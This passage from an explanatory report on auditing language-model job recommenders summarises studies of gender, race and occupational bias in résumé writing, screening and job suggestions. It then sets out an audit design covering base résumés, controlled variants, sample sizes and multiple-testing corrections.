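distance = √ Σ (actual share − equal share)²

With four sets of pronouns, an equal share is 25%, and the distance is 0 when every group receives that share. If the four groups received 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the suggestions in a category such as food service, the distance would be √(0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²), or about 0.22.

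All five models showed gender bias, but the amount varied widely. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with extra training in Basque, spread its suggestions fairly evenly over the occupations, yet some occupations went almost entirely to men. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, kept nearly the same gender balance in every category. This may partly reflect its larger sample, since small samples stray further from equal shares by chance. In German, it produced 129,416 suggestions, compared with 18,858 from Llama 3 without that training.

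Combining gender and country revealed bias even where a model looked moderately balanced on gender or country alone. For people from Canada, Latxa tended to suggest project management and computing jobs to men, and caring and cleaning jobs to women. Latxa and Llama 3 often recommended low-status jobs to women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco. Hiring decisions can show the same problem. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés in which leading models favoured women overall but put Black men at a disadvantage, which a test of gender alone would have missed.

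### Opposite biases that cancel out

Averages can also hide bias that changes direction from one occupation to another. A team at Bocconi University in Milan looked for such bias in *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026). The plan, which Elass (2024) had registered in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, was to tell a model that a job seeker is a woman, tell it that the job seeker is a man, or leave gender out, and then have models write and screen the résumés.

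Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that researchers used six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per occupation from each model. In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women's suitability scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. Where women hold more than 80%, they had an advantage of about the same size. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the average gap between men and women across all occupations was close to zero.

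A gap of 2.7% is small, but it can change who makes a shortlist. In a simulated selection, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening in the most male-dominated occupations. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that these opposite effects explain why earlier studies disagreed. He recommends auditing each occupation separately, because a model can look fair on average without being fair in any one occupation.

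The bias had two sources. When models wrote a résumé for a woman, they put more emphasis on friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. A program could predict the intended gender from the wording 81% of the time, even after the researchers removed names and pronouns. Models also scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. Giving the models detailed education and experience reduced the differences in their writing, but not the bias in their scoring.

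The Bocconi team tested screening, but the results suggest how a recommender might steer people. A penalty that varies by occupation, unlike a uniform one, can change the order of a candidate's list. Suppose a man scores 80 for a job in a mostly male occupation and 79 for one in a mostly female occupation. For a woman with the same résumé, a 2.7% penalty lowers the first score to 77.8 and a 2.7% bonus raises the second to 81.1. The mostly male job therefore ranks first for him but second for her.

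An effect of this size would reorder only jobs that were nearly tied, but a job board with thousands of vacancies has many of these. Of the five test fields, healthcare and the skilled trades are the most exposed to the effect, because women hold most American nursing jobs and very few electrician jobs.

### Changes between model generations

Results also depend on the model's age. Gao and colleagues tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White applicants, and most favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from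 March 2026, had no measurable racial or gender gap.

Only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023, so there is little evidence of how older models behaved. Gao and colleagues report averages over thousands of entry-level vacancies, so GPT-5.4-mini's gender gap of about zero could combine opposite gaps in different occupations, like those the Bocconi team found. The results also do not rule out racial bias in the hiring tools employers use, the subject of Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

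The average gap can also be small even when the name often changes the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 percentage points. For an individual applicant, the name changed the outcome about five times as often as the gap suggests. The model may be unstable, so that any small change to the text would sometimes change its decision. An audit needs to report both numbers, because an error in one applicant's favour does not help another who lost an interview over her name.

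Models that compare texts by similarity may not have changed in the same way. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports tests of three such models on résumés for nine occupations. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Job boards can use the same kind of model to shortlist vacancies, so a newer chatbot might make the final choice from a list that an older bias has already shaped.

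### The effect of alignment training

One likely cause of the change between generations is alignment training, in which developers train a language model further on examples of how they want it to behave. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, measured its effect on hiring decisions. They tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's qualifications, gender, race and disability. Ten pairs of models differed only in whether they had had alignment training.

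The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education. Alignment training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between disability and the other two traits partly to the training examples. In the one model family whose training data are fully public, examples that argue for equality covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

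This seems to contradict Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues, who found the least bias in models with instruction training, but the two studies gave the models different tasks. An unaligned model that lists jobs freely can repeat any stereotype in its training text. When Wang and colleagues asked unaligned models for hiring decisions, the models showed little demographic bias, but they looked fair partly because their decisions barely varied between candidates, even those with different qualifications.

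The contradiction with the Bocconi study is harder to resolve. Wang and colleagues found that every aligned model favoured women on average, and that the advantage grew with an occupation's pay. The Bocconi team found almost no average difference, and a penalty for women in mostly male occupations. Differences in the models and in how the candidates were built may explain some of this. If Wang and colleagues' pattern holds for recommenders, women would see slightly more well-paid jobs than men with the same résumé, whereas the Bocconi pattern would show them more jobs in fields where women already work. Nobody can yet predict the direction of a recommender's gender bias from its age or maker, so a tester has to measure it.

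Better training text may not be enough to prevent steering, because models can also form their own stereotypes. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) reports a hiring simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, in which language models learned from experience and began sorting candidates into kinds of work by ethnic group. The groups were invented, so the models can't have picked up the stereotypes from their training text. The models also did worse than people. A recommender that keeps learning from clicks or hires might develop similar biases after passing an audit.

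### Asking the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Rotar and colleagues tried this with three small open models, using 300 people's records from the job board CareerBuilder. They gave each model ten jobs from a person's history and asked for five more. The prompt referred to the person as "this user", by a pronoun, or by a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". The work history stayed the same, which makes this a closer test of a recommender than the question about a laid-off friend.

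Each list was compared with the neutral one, for "this user". One measure of similarity is the number of jobs the two lists share divided by the number of distinct jobs across both. Two lists of five that share four jobs score 4/6, or 0.67. The unfairness score is the difference in average similarity between the group whose lists were closest to the neutral ones and the group whose lists were furthest from them. If lists for "him" averaged 0.70 and lists for "her" 0.60, the score would be 0.10.

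They tried three instructions. In one, they told the model it was an unbiased recommender. In another, they asked it to reflect on possible biases, and in the third, they also named the characteristic to ignore. Lower scores in the table mean fairer results.

| Model and characteristic | No instruction | "Unbiased" role | Reflect on bias | Name the characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
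| Llama 3.1, gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Mistral, gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2, age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.1, age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral, age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

The instructions usually helped with age, and the best result on a related measure was a 74% improvement. For gender, seven of the nine combinations widened the gap, perhaps because a warning about bias gives more weight to a pronoun that would otherwise have had little effect. The gap narrowed only when the instruction named gender explicitly, and only in two of the three models. One instruction also made Llama's suggestions a noticeably worse match for the jobs people later applied for.

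The large age gaps are not all bias, since a college student may need part-time work and a recommender should take this into account. The unfairness score would also be 0 if the lists for "him" and "her" each shared no jobs with the neutral list, even if they shared none with each other. Comparing men's and women's lists directly would avoid this flaw.

These three models are small and old, but the Bocconi team got a similar result with much stronger ones. Asking those models for gender neutrality changed little, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap, regardless of occupation. An employer or job board that relies on a prompt instruction should test the system with and without it.

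### Equal treatment and bad advice

A recommender can give similar candidates similar recommendations and still suggest unsuitable jobs. If it offers helper jobs to every electrician with a master's licence, it treats men and women equally but underrates them all. If it shows only ward jobs to nurses who have asked to leave nursing, changing the name on the résumé won't reveal the fault. Equal treatment is a minimum requirement. To judge whether the recommendations are good, a tester also needs a standard for which jobs suit the candidate.

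The view also depends on deciding which differences are relevant. Almost everyone agrees that a candidate's name should not change the recommendations. A five-year gap in employment is harder to judge, since it may mean that a nurse's skills are out of date, or only that she was raising children.

A candidate's current field is relevant to job recommendations, so nobody expects a nurse and an electrician to get the same list. An audit for occupational bias can therefore test for equal treatment only by comparing résumés from the same field that differ in a detail such as an added hobby.

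## How to design an audit with résumés from five fields

An audit of a job recommender needs a set of invented résumés, a plan for changing one detail at a time, and a rule for deciding when two lists of jobs differ by more than chance. The example below uses a nurse, a sales representative, a data analyst, an electrician and a political staffer. Most of its design comes from audits of résumé screeners.

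### Writing the base résumés

Base résumés should differ between fields only where the work itself differs. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, built 1,073 résumés covering 232 job titles in a way that a tester can copy. They wanted to know whether an applicant's name changes how language models summarise a résumé, but their method works for most occupations in O\*NET:

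1. They started with OpenResume, a collection of about 3,000 artificial career histories modelled on anonymised real résumés. Each history lists a person's jobs as ESCO codes, with the length of each job but no description of the work.
2. They translated the ESCO codes into O\*NET codes and kept the 2,413 histories in which every job had a match.
3. They chose one everyday job title for each O\*NET code and used it in every résumé.
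4. Under each job they put four tasks, copied word for word from O\*NET: one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social.
5. They drew the tasks five times with different random seeds, so most careers exist in five versions with different duties.

Copying the tasks gives every field the same style, whereas a language model might write more fluently about data analysts than about electricians. But the résumés then read like official job descriptions. Nghiem and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the careers may be unrealistic and that no recruitment professionals checked them.

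The alternative is to have language models write the résumés. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 13 models write 700 résumés for 70 occupations, using seven differently worded prompts. This produces more natural text, but writing style varies by model. If one model wrote all the nurses' résumés and another wrote all the electricians', an apparent difference between the fields could come from the models' styles. To avoid this, with 20 base résumés per field, four models could each write five in every field.

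The models that write the résumés should also include some from a different family than the model under test. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model may favour text in its own style, and recommend that one family write the résumés and another score them. With four models writing, the tester can check for this bias by comparing results for résumés written by the tested model's family with results for the rest. A sensible compromise between the two methods is to take the duties from O\*NET and have several models reword them.

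Each résumé could list eight years of experience, three employers and four duties per job in about 350 words. The auditor can draw employers, colleges and home towns at random, so that no field happens to get the most prestigious ones. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a computer program assigned the details of each résumé at random and researchers sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 American job advertisements.

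Matching the résumés can't remove every difference between fields. Someone with eight years of experience may be considered mid-career as an electrician but a veteran in political campaigns. Data analysts and political staffers also don't match the categories in occupational databases as closely as nurses do, so the tester may have to combine tasks from related occupations or collect duties from job advertisements. Someone who has done the job should then read the result.

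### A trap in each field

Removing the licence from a nurse's résumé is a poor way to make her slightly less qualified. It should clear nearly all nursing jobs from her list, because she can't legally take them without it, though this is useful as a separate test. The same problem arises with electricians, who need a licence in most American states, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The résumé and the prompt should also name the same state, since a licence from one state may not be valid in another.

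A program that draws résumé tasks at random from O\*NET will also sometimes put back a licence that the tester has removed. O\*NET's *Electricians* page lists keeping a current licence as a core task, with an importance rating of 83 out of 100. The same list includes directing or training other workers, so the program may describe a junior electrician as supervising others.

Sales résumés usually contain figures, such as "reached 120% of target". If only the sales résumés have figures, the tester can't separate the effect of working in sales from the effect of having measurable results. Every résumé should include about the same number of figures, such as patients per shift for the nurse and sites completed for the electrician. The sales figures should also stay the same across variants, because a salesperson who reached 90% of target looks less capable than one who reached 120%.

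A data analyst's résumé names tools, such as "SQL" or "Tableau", that may match a job advertisement word for word. Removing a tool makes the analyst less qualified and also removes a matching word, so the tester can't tell which change affected the recommendations. Tools also go out of date quickly, but the tester can choose current ones from a public source. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) page describes a May update that lists 176 technologies employers often ask for.

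A political staffer's résumé tends to reveal a party, and models react to political cues, so the tester has to balance the parties. The tester can write half of the political résumés for each party, or write each one in two versions that differ only in the party. Invented legislators are safer than real ones because a model may have learned a lot about a real senator from its training text.

### Twelve versions of each résumé

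The example audit varies three parts of each base résumé. Job titles are either visible or masked, with "Registered Nurse" replaced by "Employee". Qualifications have three levels, set by one line about responsibility: the candidate assisted a senior colleague, worked independently, or supervised six people. The last section either lists hobbies or doesn't. Combining these options gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of each base résumé.

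One line about responsibility is a cruder change than a master electrician's licence or a nursing certificate, but it can be worded almost identically in all five fields. There is no common scale for comparing the value of a master's licence to an electrician with the value of a higher sales figure to a salesperson. If a tester changed different things in each field, they would not know whether the model had reacted differently or the changes had been larger. Field-specific credentials are better suited to pairs of candidates in the same field whose ranking is known.

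The version without hobbies should replace them with something equally short and uninformative, such as "References available on request", because leaving the section out can itself put a résumé at a disadvantage. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 base résumés and made 31 variants of each, changing only a final section called "Additional Information". They then had nine models choose between a résumé with this section and the same résumé without it. Having the section was an advantage, whatever it contained. When the models had to pick one, they chose the version with a completely neutral section 65% of the time, more often than they chose any version with hints of ethnic background.

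Chen and Xiao also wrote two texts for each combination of background and hint strength, so that no result depended on a single wording. A tester could do the same by giving half the base résumés in each field one set of hobbies and the other half another.

Some of the twelve versions differ from the base résumé in two or three ways, but the tester should only compare versions that differ from each other in one way. Yashwant and colleagues instead combined several personal traits in each of their nine variants. The variant that moved candidates furthest in the rankings, by an average of 5.3 places out of 100, described the candidate as a woman, older and disabled, so their results can't show which trait was responsible.

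### Checking the versions before the test

A program that compares texts line by line can confirm that two versions of a résumé differ only in the intended place. Yashwant and colleagues instead suggest measuring each version's similarity to the same job advertisement and treating a large change as a sign that the candidate's qualifications have shifted by mistake. The line-by-line comparison is safer because they also use this similarity as one of their measures of bias, so if it changes, the tester can't tell whether the résumé was badly written or the recommender is biased.

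The tester should also confirm that the model detects the change. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs, then asked each model to state the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. A tester auditing a recommender can similarly ask the model how senior the candidate is. If it gives the same answer for the assistant and the supervisor, an unchanged job list is to be expected.

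Masking job titles may not hide the occupation from the model. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and colleges from applications, and a simple program could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. An occupation is probably even harder to hide, especially when the duties come straight from O\*NET, because some duties, such as pulling wires through conduit, are rarely done by anyone but electricians. Masking therefore tests whether the title itself affects the list when the duties stay the same, but not what the recommender would list without information about the field.

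### Why each field needs many résumés

Suppose a tester writes one résumé per field, and the recommender suggests jobs below the electrician's level but not below the nurse's. The recommender may rank electricians too low in general, or something in that one résumé, such as a small employer or a clumsy sentence, may have affected the result. Submitting the same résumé a thousand times would measure the model's response to it precisely, but wouldn't show how the model treats other electricians' résumés.

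With *B* base résumés per field and *R* repeats of each, the uncertainty in a field's average (its standard error) is

standard error = √(*s*² / *B* + *t*² / (*BR*))

where *s* is the spread between résumés in the same field and *t* is the spread between repeats of the same résumé. Repeats shrink only the second term. As an invented example, suppose the own-field share varies by *s* = 0.15 between résumés and *t* = 0.10 between repeats:

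| Base résumés | Repeats of each | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.150 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.025 |

Spreading 100 runs across 20 résumés gives an answer about four times as precise as using one résumé for all 100. With 20 résumés, repeating each one ten times as often adds almost no precision, while doubling the number of résumés helps considerably. Gao and colleagues applied the same principle when they wrote four separate pairs of applicants for each of their 6,006 vacancies, instead of submitting one pair four times.

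The example audit uses 20 base résumés per field and five repeats, which gives

5 fields × 20 base résumés × 12 versions × 5 repeats = 6,000 runs.

In the invented example, the difference in own-field share between two fields would have a standard error of about 0.05. The shares for nurses and salespeople would have to differ by about 0.10, or one job in a list of ten, before the tester could rule out chance. Detecting smaller differences requires more résumés.

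Each base résumé accounts for 60 of the 6,000 runs, so the runs are not independent. Treating the 100 runs in the table's second row as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.018, about half its true size, and chance differences would often look real. Gaebler and colleagues dealt with this by clustering, which means calculating the uncertainty as if each original application and its altered copies were a single unit. The simplest way to do this here is to average all the runs for each base résumé, then compare the 20 averages per field.

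Comparisons between versions of the same base résumé are more precise, because that résumé's peculiarities appear in both versions and largely cancel out. In their survey of earlier research, Yashwant and colleagues point out that standard fairness software isn't built for such pairs. It takes a single set of labelled cases, and fitting paired résumés into that format loses much of their statistical power.

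### Excess own-field share

The first measure is the own-field share minus a reference share, which is the share that a good list would have:

excess own-field share = observed share − reference share

In a hypothetical example, if nine of the ten jobs recommended to a sales representative are in sales and the reference share is 0.6, the excess is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, or three more sales jobs than her list should have. The difficult part is determining the reference share.

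One source is observed moves, the share of sales representatives who stayed in sales when they changed jobs. Another is skill similarity, for which the tester lists the occupations with the most similar skills and counts how many are in sales. The third is a panel of careers advisers who write their own ten-job lists for the same résumés, without seeing the recommender's. With invented reference shares, the same list can get three different verdicts:

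| Source | Reference share | Excess | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed moves | 0.6 | 0.3 | Too many sales jobs |
| Skill similarity | 0.3 | 0.6 | Far too many sales jobs |
| Expert panel | 0.9 | 0 | No excess |

A panel of advisers can judge the actual résumés, and their disagreement shows how uncertain the reference is. But a panel costs more, and the advisers may also favor familiar jobs, which is the bias the audit is meant to detect in the model.

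O\*NET's data on electricians show how a reference based on skills might work. *Job Duties Custom List 47-2111.00* takes one of an electrician's tasks, installing and maintaining electrical equipment, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks resemble it. Only two of the first six occupations, electricians' helpers and elevator installers, are in the same major group as electricians, so the reference share would be 2/6, or 0.33. The other four, including avionics technicians, are in the group for installation and repair. The closest match is the helper's job, which most electricians would consider a step back.

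The observed share and the reference share must define the field in the same way. If the observed share includes every healthcare job but the reference includes only nurses who stayed in nursing, the excess will be too large even for a perfect recommender. Each field also needs its own reference. Nurses leave their occupation less often than most people do, so using a reference of 0.6 for every field would make a recommender look more biased towards nursing than it is.

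Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of reference. If masking the job titles lowers the own-field share from 0.9 to 0.7, the excess also drops by 0.2 whatever the reference, because the same number is subtracted from both shares. To judge the list itself, the tester still needs a reference and should choose it before seeing any results. It is safest to report the excess over every available reference.

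### Level gap

The second measure uses O\*NET's Job Zones, which group occupations by how much education, experience and training they need. The level gap is the recommended job's zone minus the zone of the candidate's latest job, so a negative number means the recommended job is below the candidate's level. Electricians are in Zone 3 and their helpers in Zone 2. In an invented list of ten jobs recommended to an electrician, four are in Zone 2, five in Zone 3 and one in Zone 4. The average gap is (−4 + 0 + 1) / 10 = −0.3.

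Jobs above and below the candidate's zone cancel out in an average. A list with five jobs one zone too low and five one zone too high has an average gap of zero, although none of the ten is at the candidate's level. The tester should therefore also report the share of jobs below the candidate's zone and the share above it.

Job zones don't capture differences in seniority within an occupation. O\*NET's *Job Zones* file assigns one zone to each occupation code, and O\*NET lists both "Staff Nurse" and "Charge Nurse" as titles for registered nurses. If the recommender offers an ordinary staff job to a charge nurse, who runs a shift, the level gap is zero. The gap is also zero when a master electrician gets jobs for newly qualified electricians. To catch these errors, the tester also needs a rating of each job's seniority within its occupation, preferably from people who work in the field and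 don't know which version of the résumé produced the list.

O\*NET has also merged Zone 1, for work that needs almost no preparation, with Zone 2 because Zone 1 had too few occupations left (Rivkin and Gregory, 2025, *O\*NET Job Zones in Transition*). The new system took effect in February 2026, with updated zones for 325 occupations. The merged zone is Zone 2 in O\*NET's *Job Zone Reference*, so dishwashers and dental laboratory technicians are now on the same level.

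Greenberg Traurig's *DOL Raises the Bar for Computer Systems Analysts* reports that computer systems analysts moved from O\*NET Job Zone 3 to Zone 4 in 2026. Recommending that job to a candidate who already works in Zone 4 counted as a step down under the old data, but now counts as a move at the same level. An audit therefore has to name the O\*NET release it used, and anyone comparing it with an older audit has to recalculate both with the same release.

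### The hobby effect

The third measure uses Jaccard overlap, the shared-jobs ratio that Rotar and colleagues used to compare lists. Suppose two runs of the same résumé share eight of their ten jobs. The two lists contain 12 different jobs, so the overlap is 8/12 = 0.67. If a run with hobbies and a run without them share seven jobs, the overlap is 7/13 = 0.54. The hobby effect is the difference, 0.67 − 0.54 = 0.13. In this example, the hobbies changed one more job than resubmitting the same résumé did.

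Nghiem and colleagues used the same comparison for names. They measured how many words two summaries shared when only the name changed, and subtracted the overlap between two runs with the same name. Changing the name reduced the overlap slightly in all four models. It rarely caused a large change in summaries that were otherwise stable. Of the résumés whose summaries changed unusually much after a name swap, 72% to 88% also did so when the researchers repeated the run with the same name. If recommenders behave similarly, most large hobby effects will come from résumés whose job lists already vary between identical runs, so the tester should check whether a few such résumés account for the whole average effect.

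Running each version five times gives 10 pairs of runs without hobbies, 10 pairs with them, and 25 pairs that mix the two. The tester estimates the hobby effect by averaging the overlap within each version and subtracting the average for the mixed pairs. Two settings for job titles and three for responsibility give six such estimates per base résumé, which the tester can average into one number.

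Before counting shared jobs, the auditor has to decide which titles mean the same job. If "RN" and "registered nurse" count as different, the overlap will be too low. Jaccard overlap also ignores order, so it stays at 1 if adding a hobby to the résumé only reorders the list, even if the best job drops from first place to tenth. Reporting the average number of places the shared jobs move shows this change.

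Variation between repeated runs is too weak a baseline by itself, because adding any words may change the list of recommended jobs. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on questions about patients after changing the patient's stated gender or the style of the description. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the question did. The study then compared these edits with rewordings that kept the meaning and changed the same share of the text, and 12 of the 14 effects disappeared.

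The rewording has to be about as large as the edit. For one of the questions, 6% of answers changed when the researchers reworded 5% of the text, and 14% changed when they reworded 60%. In the example audit, the tester could reword another line of each base résumé, changing about as many words as the hobbies do. If the reworded version also has an overlap of 0.54 with the original, the recommender is unstable, which matters to its users, but it isn't reacting to hobbies in particular.

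Rewording a résumé can accidentally change its meaning, which makes the baseline too strict and could hide a small but real effect. The audit therefore also needs a change that ought to alter the list, such as adding the line "Seeking work outside my current field". If adding that line changes the list no more than rewording does, either the recommender doesn't use candidates' stated preferences or the test is too weak to detect anything. Running one reworded version and one version with this line five times each for all 100 base résumés would add 1,000 runs to the 6,000.

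### The order of the prompt

A chatbot that writes its list freely receives one résumé and a request, so the main precaution is to keep the résumé's sections in the same order. Other recommenders give the model a set of vacancies to rank, and the order of the vacancies then matters too. Rozado gave 22 models a job description with two résumés and found that they chose the first résumé 63.5% of the time. This preference was significant in 21 of the models, and the other model preferred the second résumé. Labels also had an effect. When "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names, the models chose A 52.3% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so a tester should measure these effects again in a current model.

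If a recommender compares vacancies two at a time, the tester can present each pair in both orders. For longer lists, the tester can shuffle the vacancies before each repeat. Shuffling affects the hobby measure because two repeats of the same résumé then also differ in vacancy order. The tester should therefore compare runs with and without hobbies only when their vacancy orders also differ. Otherwise, shuffling would lower only the overlap between repeat runs and could hide a real hobby effect.

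The results also depend on whether the model may call two options equal. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of their nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. Without ties, the results seemed to show severe discrimination, but the apparent discrimination came mostly from the options' position and from having the extra section. The tester should follow the real product's rule, because that rule affects its users.

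The wording of the request could also affect the results. Gaebler and colleagues had a model translate their prompt into a foreign language and back, which gave them four versions with different words and the same meaning. Results across these versions varied only slightly more than chance would explain. A tester can repeat part of the audit with such prompts, but needs identical wording to measure how much results vary from run to run.

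### Testing many things at once

The example audit makes four comparisons within each field: masked titles against visible titles, less responsibility against the base level, more responsibility against the base level, and hobbies against no hobbies. With three measures and five fields, that makes 60 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a recommender with no faults would still produce about three false alarms.

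The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 60 tests, a result counts only if its *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect) is below 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008. This makes false alarms rare but misses many real effects. Yang and colleagues applied the correction within groups of 12 tests.

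Yashwant and colleagues and Rozado used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the reported findings. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th one with 0.05 × *k* / 60. The last *p*-value that falls below its limit counts as a finding, along with all the smaller ones. In this invented example, the remaining 55 *p*-values are all above their limits:

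| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | No |
| 4 | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.0042 | No |

The first four results count, including the third, because the fourth is below its limit. Bonferroni would keep only the first.

Occupational bias requires a difference between fields, and none of these 60 tests measures one. A significant hobby effect for salespeople but not for nurses isn't enough, since the two effects could be almost the same size and fall just on either side of the limit. The tester should compare the effects directly, for example by shuffling the field labels among the 100 base résumés several thousand times and counting how often the five field averages end up at least as far apart as they really were. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the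 difference between fields is probably real. This adds one test for each effect, and these tests need the same correction.

The tester should also decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, because with enough runs even a trivial one becomes statistically significant. Yashwant and colleagues set their limits before calculating any results, and warn that an auditor who can adjust them afterwards will be tempted to do so until the report looks right. In their example, 86 of 90 results passed and four were borderline. One of the four was for the neutral résumés, which had no added personal traits, so a borderline result isn't always a sign of bias.

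## Whether models favour the candidate's current field too much

No known study has directly tested whether language models favour a candidate's current field too much. A study could do so by masking the job titles on a résumé, or by comparing the scores of two people who could do a sales job equally well, one from sales and one from nursing. The evidence below is indirect, and most of it comes from résumé screeners.

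Most hiring audits don't test whether models favour a candidate's current field. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compares matched résumés by gender and race, but not by field. Nghiem and colleagues kept only vacancies close to the candidate's own title and occupation, so the models they tested never had to judge a career changer. This restriction makes sense in a study of names, because a candidate with no chance of getting a job would be rejected whatever name was on the résumé.

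*PJB* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 297 Chinese job advertisements and nearly 200,000 résumés. It lists recognising transferable skills from another industry among the hard parts of matching. But it uses crude rules to identify the advertisements that need this kind of inference, such as a description of at least 700 characters or an age limit. Those rules don't show where the suitable candidates had worked before, so a model could do well on these advertisements and still underrate career changers.

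### Past industry, skills and experience

The nearest thing to a direct test is *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025), who all work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They invented 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of a set of attributes that included skills, years of experience, daily rate and past industry. They paired each profile with 16 invented projects and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate, on a ten-point scale, how likely the client was to hire the person. Because each attribute varied independently of the others, they could estimate its separate effect on the score.

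| Difference from a perfectly matched profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the site | −1.19 |
| Distant skills | −0.69 |
| Different but closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Past work in another industry | about −0.05 |

Past industry hardly mattered, but this doesn't show whether models favour a candidate's current field too much, because every candidate was a developer applying for development work. A developer who moves from a bank to an online shop has changed industry without changing field. A second test, on web copywriters, gave a similar pattern with larger penalties for mismatched skills, but it also covered only one occupation.

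A real career changer would differ in the attributes that lower scores the most. The effects in the experiment were nearly additive, since a simple sum explained 90% of the variation in scores. A candidate with distant skills and too little relevant experience would therefore lose about 0.69 + 2.25 = 2.94 points, almost sixty times the penalty for a different industry. If other fields work the same way, a model could keep recommending nursing jobs to nurses without giving any weight to the job title "nurse".

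Whether such a penalty is a fault depends on what the model counts as experience. A nurse who has trained ward staff for eight years has relevant experience for a job training hospital staff, and a model that ignores it will underrate her. Hoffmann and colleagues included no candidates like her, but they found that the model penalised women more than men for a mismatched industry. The penalty for changing career may therefore also depend on gender.

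### Three résumés for three jobs

Kevin Webster, an independent researcher, did move résumés between fields, though only between office jobs. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, which he later revised, tested eight chatbots through free accounts. Several came in a fast and a slower version, which made 13 variants. He wrote three résumés, each with its own target job:

- a senior finance manager with two degrees in business and finance, applying to be a finance director at PepsiCo
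- an HR manager at a shop, with an online degree in human resources, applying for an HR manager's job at a Fortune 500 company
- a team manager at a bank, with a degree in graphic design and a background in call centres, applying to be a senior vice president in American Express's fraud division

Three recruiters scored each résumé for its own job. The candidates' average scores were 76, 55 and 33, so they were strong, middling and weak as intended.

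Webster then removed the names and had every variant score every résumé for every job, which gave nine pairings. The prompt, sent in a new chat each time, asked the model to act as a recruiter with more than 20 years' experience and give a score from 1 to 100. Two of the fast variants scored the candidates for the HR job very differently:

| Résumé | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
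| Bank team manager | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Webster summarised all nine pairings using omega squared (ω²), which estimates how much of the variation in scores depends on whether the résumé matched the job, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Across the 13 variants, it ranged from 0.00 for Grok to 0.79 for ChatGPT.

Grok favoured the candidate's current field too little. A recommender built on its scores wouldn't limit the finance manager to finance jobs, but it would have almost no basis for ranking them above HR jobs. Someone who only counted the fields on its list might think the list was adventurous.

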